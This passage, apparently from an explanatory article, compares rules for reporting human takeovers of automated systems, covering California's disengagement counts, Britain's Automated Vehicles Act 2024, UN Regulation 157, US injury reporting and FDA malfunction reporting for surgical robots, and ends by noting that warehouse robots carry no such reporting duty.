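California's annual count of disengagements was unusual internationally. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes a company answerable for how each vehicle drives and lets the government demand information from that company, but it sets no limit on interventions.

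The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, comes closer to counting takeovers. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person remains ready to take over. The car must record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it, so that investigators can find out whether the person or the system was driving before a crash. The manufacturer must report critical incidents to the authorities, but it doesn't have to send them a regular count of takeovers.

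For robots outside road traffic, safety regulators mostly ask about injuries. American employers must report a worker's death within 8 hours and a hospital admission within 24, whether or not a robot caused it. The closest parallel to California's new rule is in medicine, where makers of surgical robots must tell the Food and Drug Administration about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again, even if nobody was hurt. No general American rule requires the owner of a warehouse robot to report how often people help it, so the packing robot could need its 12 rescues every shift for years without the customer or supplier having to tell anyone else.
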